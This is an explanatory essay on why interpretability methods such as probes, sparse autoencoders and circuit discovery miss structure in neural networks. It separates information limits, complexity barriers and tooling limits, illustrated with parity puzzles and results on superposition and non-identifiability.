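# Hard Problems or Weak Tools: Why Interpretability Methods Miss Structure in Neural Networks

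## What do interpretability methods look for, and what does it mean to miss it?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs improve, rather than writing its rules by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. The paper defines understanding a mechanism as having knowledge of it that lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or helps them reach another practical goal, such as controlling the network.

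Interpretability methods often find less structure than researchers believe a network contains, and sometimes less than the researchers themselves put there. Whether this is because the problem is hard or the method is weak depends on what the method was meant to find.

### Weights, activations and features

The weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed afterward. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, most of the computation happens in attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and in small feed-forward networks called MLPs. Each component reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 entries at each position.

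Single entries and single units (neurons) rarely have a plain meaning, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually assume that the network represents a property of the input, such as "is written in French", as a direction in the space of activations. A property represented in this way is a feature. If feature *i* has strength f_i on the current input and direction w_i, the activation vector is roughly the weighted sum

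h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d.

The assumption may have exceptions. Several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and researchers disagree about whether such a circle is one curved feature or several straight ones close together.

A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than m features in that space, so some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks and left open how far the result carries over to real ones. When directions overlap, a reading along one feature's direction also picks up its neighbours. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on most inputs.

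*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is independently on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off (value 0), and the network stores h = f_1 − f_2. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is right whenever at most one of them is on. When both are on, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that state from both being off. Both are on with probability p², so the decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear decoders could easily conclude that the network barely represents either feature.

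### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery

A linear probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Given recorded activations h, each labeled for that property, it fits a direction v and a constant c so that v·h + c predicts the label. It returns the direction, which is scored by its accuracy on held-out examples. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on transcripts of board games, and Shi and colleagues report that linear probes on the chess model scored 0.98 out of 1 at reading properties of the board. A high score shows that the property can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. In the same study, probes on a network with random, untrained weights still reached 0.89 for castling rights, because those rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript.

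A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to approximate each activation using a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. Its training activations often come from hundreds of millions of words or word fragments. An encoder turns each activation h into a vector of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ as the sum of the dictionary directions weighted by z, plus a constant. In the standard version, set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The SAE returns the dictionary and, for every activation, the entries that were active. The paper's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 directions.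 The most common score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than the average activation. Other scores measure whether the model still predicts text well when ĥ replaces h, or whether a description in words predicts when an entry will be active. None of these scores compares the dictionary with the network's own features, because nobody has a list of those features for an ordinary network.

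Circuit discovery looks for the part of a network that suffices to produce one behaviour. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. The researcher chooses a task and usually supplies pairs of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task in which the model should produce D after A B C D … A B C. The researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupt prompt that lacks the relevant signal, then repeats one run with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. If the output hardly changes, that component matters little for this task. The ACDC algorithm applies this test along the edges of the graph and deletes those with little effect, while faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. The remaining graph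 is the circuit. Researchers score it on faithfulness, which measures how closely the output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit has been replaced. On the scale in *MechRL* (2026), an exact match scores 1 and a circuit with every edge cut scores 0.

That score depends on whether the researcher replaces the removed parts with zeros, averages, or values from another prompt. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which changing only this choice could reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The prompts can also hide part of a circuit. In one programming task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), both prompts in each pair contained the same variable name, so swapping activations between them could not reveal the components that copy the name. Replacing activations with averages gave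 more complete circuits.

All three methods require access to the inside of the network, which is stronger than access to inputs and outputs alone. Someone with the weights can run the network on any input, as an outside user can, and can also read and change the activations. No number of outputs can determine the exact weights, because reordering a layer's neurons together with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

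### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and the worst case

A search can take too long even with complete access to the network. If a circuit is any subset of a network's neurons, a network with 100 neurons has 2^100 candidate circuits, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion each second would need about 40 trillion years, and one extra neuron would double the time. Growth like 2^n is exponential. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size n. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which the same computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. Theorists use polynomial time as their working definition of "efficient".

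P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Sudoku on grids of any size is a standard example of an NP problem, since a filled grid is quick to check even when it is slow to fill. A question about circuits can have the same form. For example, we can ask whether a network contains a circuit of at most 20 neurons that reproduces the network's output on one particular input, and check any proposed circuit by running it and comparing the outputs. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Most specialists expect the answer to be no.

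A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. The usual proof is a reduction, a fast translation of a problem already known to be hard into the new one. To show that finding circuits is hard, a theorist turns each instance of the known problem into a network that has a small circuit exactly when the instance has a solution. A fast method for finding circuits would then solve the known problem quickly too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved many circuit questions NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network. The algorithm is given the whole network in these problems, so the difficulty does not come from restricted access.

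NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but the hard instances may be unusual, and the networks that a reduction builds need not resemble trained ones. The instances that arise in practice can be much easier. For example, satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-hard, yet engineers who verify chip designs routinely solve very large instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about interpretability problems to justify narrower assumptions. They add that experiments with existing methods suggest the problems are at least as hard in practice as in theory. This second argument is weaker, because a poor method would also fail on an easy problem.

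### What a miss looks like

Misses are clearest on planted structure, because the researchers built it in and know the right answer. They choose a set of directions, generate artificial activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and compare its dictionary with the original directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues count a planted feature as recovered if any dictionary direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 with it, whereas *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs directions one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs. In Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the planted features while explaining about 71% of the variance. This recovery rate is specific to the artificial data and the matching rule, and it applies to a language model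 only to the extent that the model's real features resemble the planted ones.

For an ordinary network, researchers have no known correct explanation to check against, so they look for misses in what their own explanation leaves out. They call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild its "dark matter". They also measure what is left out in other ways, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as interchangeable. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a sparse substitute and found that 39% of the weighted influence running from input to output passed through error terms, which represent what the substitute failed to capture. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and judged that they had a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Engels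 and colleagues (2025) could predict most of the variation in the size of an SAE's error from the activation itself, with R² between 0.70 and 0.95. The error is therefore partly systematic, though this does not show whether a better dictionary would capture what is missing.

Disagreement between runs is a third sign. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Either each run missed features that the other found, or the data allow more than one good dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer evidence for the second explanation. Across 96 runs on GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of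 the time on average. The features that almost never reappeared had little individual effect on reconstruction. Together they spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. The 30% and 75% figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

Some of the disagreement also shrinks with more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words). On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference with 5 million training tokens, and 29% did with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million.

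Circuits vary between runs too. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five models, varying how common the copied words were, and obtained visibly different sets of edges. But a core of edges shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. In these transformers, the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

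## How can one failure come from a hard problem and another from a weak tool?

An SAE that recovers 7% of the planted features and a circuit search that returns different edges on each run have both fallen short, but the scores do not reveal why. Four causes can produce the same miss:

- No such structure exists: the researcher expected a feature or circuit that the network does not have, and the empty result is correct.
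- An information limit: the structure exists, but the available data and access leave more than one answer open, however much computation the researcher spends.
- A complexity barrier: the data determine the answer, but no efficient method finds it for the problem as stated.
- A tooling limitation: the data determine the answer and an affordable method would find it, but the researcher used a different method.

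More data or deeper access can overcome an information limit, and a better algorithm can overcome a tooling limitation with the same data. The researcher has to change the problem to get past a complexity barrier, for example by accepting an approximate answer.

Statisticians make a similar distinction. Wu and Xu (2018), in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, separate an information threshold, below which no method can succeed however long it runs, from a computational threshold, above which a polynomial-time method succeeds. These thresholds can differ, as an example in Wein's *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) shows. In a random network of n points, each pair is linked with probability one half, and someone has hidden a group of points that are all linked to each other. With a million points, nobody can identify a hidden group smaller than about 40, because groups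 of that size also arise by chance. The known polynomial-time algorithms need a group on the order of 1,000, the square root of n. Between those sizes an exhaustive search would succeed, but nobody knows a fast method. Wein asks whether no efficient algorithm exists in this range or researchers have yet to find one, and concedes that they lack the tools to prove that none exists. Researchers can therefore go decades without knowing whether the problem is hard or their methods are weak.

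### A hidden parity

A small puzzle can show all four causes. There are n = 100 bits, each on or off, and k = 10 of them form a secret set. The output is 1 if an odd number of the secret bits are on and 0 otherwise, a function called a parity. The researcher has to find the secret set from examples, each consisting of a random setting of all 100 bits and its output.

There are about 1.73 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 bits out of 100, so identifying the right set takes about 44 bits of information. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets. A wrong set gives a different parity from the secret set exactly when an odd number of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets are on, which happens for half of all inputs. After m examples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is therefore about 1.73 × 10^13 / 2^m. After 54 examples, this number is about 0.001, so the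 chance that any wrong set still fits is roughly one in a thousand.

With only 30 examples, about 16,000 wrong sets fit every answer. A faster computer could list these sets sooner, but it couldn't identify the secret set because the examples don't contain enough information. About as many sets would fit 30 answers produced by coin flips, so the researcher can't tell whether a secret set exists.

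Now suppose the researcher has a million examples and tests each bit separately for correlation with the output. The test finds nothing, because whether a given secret bit is on or off, the other nine are as likely to make the total odd as even, so the output is 1 half the time. Every wrong set also has zero correlation with the output, even one containing nine of the ten secret bits, so a search that improves its guess step by step has no signal to show that it is getting close. More data only brings the measured correlations nearer to zero.

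A theorem extends this failure to statistical-query algorithms, a large class of methods that use only averages over examples, each accurate to within some tolerance τ. Any such algorithm that can learn an arbitrary parity on d bits must either make exponentially many queries or need exponentially accurate averages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this is because one query can noticeably test only about 1/τ² parities out of the 2^d possible. With a tolerance of 0.001 and d = 100, that is about a million out of 10^30.

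Someone who knew only this theorem might conclude that the problem is hard, but individual examples make it easy. Let s_i be 1 if bit i is secret and 0 if it is not. Each example, with bits x_1 to x_100 and output y, then gives one equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

s_1 x_1 + s_2 x_2 + … + s_100 x_100 = y.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding equations together to cancel unknowns, solves for all the s_i at once. Random equations are sometimes redundant, so the researcher needs slightly more than 100 of them. With 110, the chance that they fail to determine a unique answer is about one in a thousand. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes that elimination on m equations in d unknowns takes on the order of md² steps. That is only about a million steps here, so the one-at-a-time test failed because the tool was weak, not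 because the problem was hard.

With between 54 and 100 examples, the data determine the set, but plain elimination does not find it. Elimination ignores that only ten bits are secret, so it cannot rule out many larger sets that also fit the data. The researcher can instead record the answers that each set of five bits would give, then look for two sets whose combined answers match the data. There are about 75 million sets of five, which a laptop can handle. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) reports that the fastest known method for so few examples takes roughly as many steps as there are half-sized sets, and lists as an open question whether a polynomial-time method exists. Extra data can therefore make a problem computationally easier even when the smaller sample already determined the answer.

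### The same parity with some wrong answers

Suppose next that a random 10% of the answers are wrong and the researcher does not know which. The data still determine the secret set. About 170 examples, roughly three times as many as before, leave less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that any wrong set fits as well as the right one. (At 50% the answers would be coin flips, and no number of examples would help.)

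Elimination now fails, because adding equations also combines their errors. If the researcher adds t equations, the result is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8^t/2, which is about 55% for ten equations and almost exactly 50% for fifty.

One repair is to keep trying new groups of 100 independent examples until every example in a group is clean. The researcher solves each group and checks the solution against further examples, since the right set agrees with about 90% of them and a wrong set with about half. All 100 examples are clean with probability 0.9^100, so the method takes about 38,000 tries on average. At a million steps per try, a computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes in under a minute. With 1,000 bits, the method needs 1,000 clean examples and about 6 × 10^45 tries.

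Faster algorithms exist, but none runs in polynomial time. In 2003 Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published one that takes time 2^O(n/log n), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. It divides the bits into blocks, groups examples that agree on the last block, and adds examples within a group so that this block cancels. It repeats this block by block until a single bit remains. Each final equation combines only about √n original ones, so it is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote over many such equations recovers the right answer. The algorithm also needs 2^O(n/log n) examples. Lyubashevsky's 2005 version needs only n^(1+γ) examples, where γ is any small positive constant, but takes time 2^O(n/log log n). In September 2026, Kothari, Lin and Manohar wrote in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* that these two results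 were still the best known after more than 20 years.

Kothari and colleagues give an algorithm for showing that no secret set exists. A failed search can't show this, because a better search might have succeeded. Given enough random answers, their algorithm outputs a certificate that no set of bits agrees with noticeably more than half of the answers. It takes about as long as the 2003 search algorithm. They knew of no earlier method for this task that was faster than trying every set.

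The evidence that noisy parity is hard is substantial but indirect. Cryptographers have based encryption and authentication schemes on it. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that it stays hard even if the share of wrong answers shrinks to about 1/√n as n grows. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) adds a proof that statistical-query algorithms need exponential time. This proof is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may show only the limits of that family of algorithms. A similar bound holds for clean parity, which elimination solves quickly, and the 2003 algorithm beats the bound on the noisy version. Kothari and colleagues proved a lower bound for another family, the sum-of-squares hierarchy of powerful optimisation methods. Researchers usually read that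 bound as exponential time, but the team's own algorithm handles the same equations faster.

### Growth, single instances and access

A complexity barrier describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and it does not make any particular instance hard. The noisy puzzle with 100 bits takes less than a minute. The figure of 6 × 10^45 for 1,000 bits is the work required by the retry method, and it overstates the difficulty if only ten bits are secret. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten among 1,000 bits, so even checking every set would take far less work. A still faster method is to guess 95 bits at random, hoping they include all ten secret ones, and solve for those 95 alone. This takes about 6 × 10^14 small eliminations, a large but conceivable computation. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) develops algorithms for problems with few secret bits and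 few wrong answers.

If k stays at ten while n grows, checking every set takes time on the order of n^10, which is polynomial, so the problem can be hard only if k grows too. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the conjecture that no algorithm finds a noisy parity of k bits in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. Less noise also makes the problem easier. If only one answer in a thousand is wrong, the retry method needs about three tries for 1,000 bits.

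An algorithm's running time can also grow more slowly with input size without making any practical instance easier. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three variables per clause, requires time exponential in the number of variables n. Many hardness results rested on this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day later with a proof formalized in Lean, a computer proof checker. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number of more than 39,000 digits. A hardness assumption can therefore fall, but refuting it may not help in practice. The new running times are still not polynomial,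 so they do not settle P versus NP.

In interpretability, better access is often the most useful way around a barrier. Suppose a trained network computes the parity, and the researcher can choose its inputs instead of only receiving random examples. Flipping a secret bit while holding the others fixed always changes the output, and flipping any other bit never does, so 101 runs reveal the whole set. If the network gives the wrong output on a random 10% of inputs, the researcher can still find the set by repeating the comparison on several dozen different inputs for each bit and taking a majority vote. For 1,000 bits, this needs fewer than 200,000 runs. Testing one bit at a time works here because the researcher intervenes on the inputs, whereas it fails when the researcher only observes correlations.

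Reading the weights may remove the barrier too. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) examined networks that learn parities by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. With a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs at least n^Ω(k) computational steps, a number whose exponent grows in proportion to k. The paper's experiments came close to this limit, and the trained networks had picked out the secret bits. Training has then already done the search, and the result is in the weights. Some questions about weights are still hard, as the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues show.

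### Removing components one at a time

Circuit discovery also intervenes, usually on one component at a time. This can miss important components when a network combines them differently from the parity puzzle. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, as in an OR gate. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still produces the behaviour. A researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour.

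An algorithm that deletes unimportant edges as it goes, like ACDC, keeps one of the two components. Once it has deleted A, B becomes essential and stays. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour and can score well on faithfulness, but it omits half of the mechanism. Which half it omits can depend on the order of the tests, so two runs on the same network can return different circuits.

Testing in the opposite direction exposes the OR gate. The researcher starts from the corrupt run, in which the behaviour is absent, and restores one component at a time. Restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back. This test misses AND gates, where both components are necessary and restoring only one leaves the behaviour absent. Removal detects AND gates, because removing either component stops the behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) combined the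 two directions to recover paths that standard discovery omits. Missing these simple gates is therefore a limitation of the tool.

Language models do contain backups of this kind. When researchers remove an important attention head, other heads may increase their contribution and partly compensate. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 suggesting that, when data has a hierarchical structure, gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate if one is removed.

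Removing components together can expose backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set. Among 100 components there are 4,950 pairs, which a researcher could test exhaustively, and 1.73 × 10^13 sets of ten, the same number as in the parity puzzle. As with the clean parity, the number of sets an exhaustive search must try doesn't establish a complexity barrier. A method that uses gradients or reads the weights might avoid most of the search.

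Even a deliberate search for backup circuits can find nothing and leave the reason unclear. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four language models use to handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In each model, the researchers removed the edges of the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and reran the gradient-based discovery method on what was left. The circuits it found had near-zero faithfulness in all four models. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that the same method could detect. The researchers caution that a backup might still appear with a different objective or different prompts, or might be spread over a much larger set of edges.

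## When does the network leave more than one answer open?

In the parity puzzle, collecting more examples removed the ambiguity. But some questions about networks stay ambiguous no matter how many examples a researcher collects, because several explanations fit everything the researcher can observe equally well. Statisticians call this kind of information limit non-identifiability. Sometimes a different kind of data can overcome it, or an assumption that rules out some of the explanations.

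### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a simple example. The weighted sum of feature directions is y = Wz, where y is the activation vector with m entries, z lists the strengths of the d features, and each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. A researcher who knows y and W must solve m equations in d unknowns to find z. If d is larger than m and a solution exists, there are infinitely many solutions.

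Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone produces this activation at strength 1. The first two together also produce it, at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. More generally, the strengths 0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t) and t fit for every number t. If the researcher knows that only one feature is active at a time, t must be 1 and the answer is unique. If two features may be active at once, t = 0 also fits, and the researcher cannot tell from the activation which answer is right.

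Sparsity therefore helps only if W keeps sparse combinations apart. Suppose at most k features are active, and two different lists z and z′ give the same y. Then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. The answer is unique if W never turns such a list into zero. The restricted isometry property is a stronger version of this condition, under which W roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. In symbols, W has the property at order s with constant δ_s if

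(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. At order 2k, any constant below 1 makes the sparse answer unique. If the constant is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, a polynomial-time method also finds that answer. Among all the lists that fit y, it chooses the one with the smallest total strength ‖z‖₁. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, notes that small errors in y then cause only small errors in z.

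Random directions have this property with high probability once m is of the order k·log(d/k). A language model's directions are not random, and nobody has a full list of them to check. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) mentions an alternative condition based on the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, but computing that number is typically intractable. For real networks, researchers have to assume that W meets one of these conditions.

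### What a linear reader can recover

Choosing the list with the smallest total strength is a nonlinear method. A linear probe instead reads feature i with one fixed direction b_i, and its reading is

b_i·y = z_1(b_i·w_1) + z_2(b_i·w_2) + … + z_d(b_i·w_d).

Ideally b_i·w_i would be 1 for every feature and every other product would be 0, but this is impossible when d exceeds m. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions are needed to keep the error in every reading within ε, for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that m must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(d/k), and that k²·log d is enough, up to a constant factor.

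The k² factor comes from the worst case. Random directions in m dimensions overlap by up to about √(log d/m). If k active features all push a reading the same way, the error can reach k times that amount, and keeping it below ε takes about k²·log d/ε² dimensions. The lower bound shows that choosing better directions and probes can't reduce this number much. When m is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Garg and colleagues count these pairs to show that some probe picks up at least k other features with the same sign, so an input that activates those k features makes the probe's reading too inaccurate.

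Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features, of which 100 are active at once. With natural logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1, nonlinear recovery needs 100 × ln 10,000, or about 920 dimensions. The linear formula gives (10,000/ln 100) × ln 10,000, or 20,000 dimensions. A typical transformer has 4,096, well above the nonlinear estimate but far below the linear one.

These figures are only illustrative. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound for errors above √5·k^(3/2)/√d, which is about 2.2 here. That is larger than any feature's strength, so the theorem does not strictly cover the example. With 20 million features, it would cover an error of just over 0.5, and the two figures would be about 1,200 and 26,500.

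Even taken at face value, the figure of 20,000 applies only to linear readers. If 920 dimensions are enough, the 4,096 numbers determine which features are active, and a nonlinear method that knows W can find them in polynomial time. A linear probe's failure would then be a limitation of the tool. Like the statistical-query bound for clean parity, the theorem covers a family of tools that another method can outperform. This family includes the encoder of a standard SAE, which adds a constant and a nonlinear activation function to each linear probe. Garg and colleagues show that these additions do not greatly increase the number of features the probes can handle.

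Linear readers may also do better on ordinary inputs than on the worst one. Vompa fixes the set of active features and draws the directions at random, so that much of the interference cancels. Without noise, it is then enough that

m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2d/δ),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This grows with k, not k². The constants still matter, however. For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, whereas k·ln d alone is about 1,400. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer dimensions may do.

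There is also reason to expect networks to favour features that linear probes can read. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, just as a probe does, so it has the same difficulty reading other features, and the network gains little from a feature it cannot use. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can implement iterative nonlinear decoding, which would let them use more densely packed features, but the proof does not establish whether trained language models do this.

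### When the dictionary is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows the dictionary W, but in practice the researcher has only activations and must find W as well as the strengths z. Without further assumptions, the activations can't determine W, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary WM with strengths M⁻¹z produces exactly the same activations as W with z. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore distinguish recovering the code z for a known dictionary, which the restricted isometry property makes possible, from recovering the dictionary itself. Recovering the dictionary also requires sparse and varied data.

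In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a uniqueness result for dictionaries of features. They assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most k of the dictionary's d directions, that the dictionary satisfies a suitable form of the left-hand inequality of the restricted isometry property, and that the data contain richly varied strengths for every set of k features. Any rival dictionary that meets the same isometry condition, fits all the activations, and has the same length and sparsity must then be the original in a different order. No rival can fit the activations with fewer features per input. Longer rival dictionaries remain possible, but a shorter one must sometimes use at least twice as many features per input.

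The theorem depends on varied data. If two features always occur together at the same relative strength, one combined direction describes them just as well as two directions. More activations from the same source would not help tell the features apart, but texts that contain one without the other would.

The theorem also assumes that the network has such features, and it does not give a method for finding them. Peng and colleagues offer some indirect support for the assumption. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features recovered by SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all of the larger SAEs they trained.

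### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuits can be ambiguous in the same way, and so can the algorithms that researchers read from them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured this in networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example computed XOR, the parity of two bits, and had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

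They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the logic-gate readings of its neurons that fit the activations. A neuron that takes several values can be read as more than one gate, depending on where the researcher draws the line between "on" and "off", and the number of possible readings multiplies with each such neuron. The circuits averaged 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

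They also searched in the other direction, starting from two different logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each assignment of values to neurons with interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs, as circuit discovery does, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. The search found 159 assignments that passed every test, including some for each formula, so even a perfect score on a demanding causal test did not narrow the explanation to one algorithm.

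Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the team skipped the densest circuits. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

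The numbers are large partly because the tasks are simple. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a circuit can pass with little evidence in its favour. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, and the count fell as gates were added, up to about four. Some of the 85 circuits also contain others, so they are not 85 separate mechanisms. The two formulas are a more serious case because they describe different steps.

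Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models answered "Scar". Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where copying all 12 activations changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

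Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. The study is a small pilot, and it shows only that different neurons can change the model's answer, not that two complete circuits can each produce it.

### Explanations of random networks

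In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This drop alone doesn't show that the selected neurons store facts about capitals. When Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The neurons' values were nearly constant across the questions, so there was no evidence that they carried anything specific to a city.

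*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many cases in which a standard analysis supports a false conclusion. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis common then found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions shown, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper cites similar results in interpretability, where probes, SAEs and circuit methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

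Some of these errors have ordinary statistical causes, such as small samples or a measurement that does not match the claim. The paper argues that non-identifiability is the deeper problem and takes two forms. With probes and SAEs, many different models often fit the same recorded activations, so the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. With circuits, the network itself may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so the remedy is to test more kinds of intervention.

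The paper proposes catching false discoveries by running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If r of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

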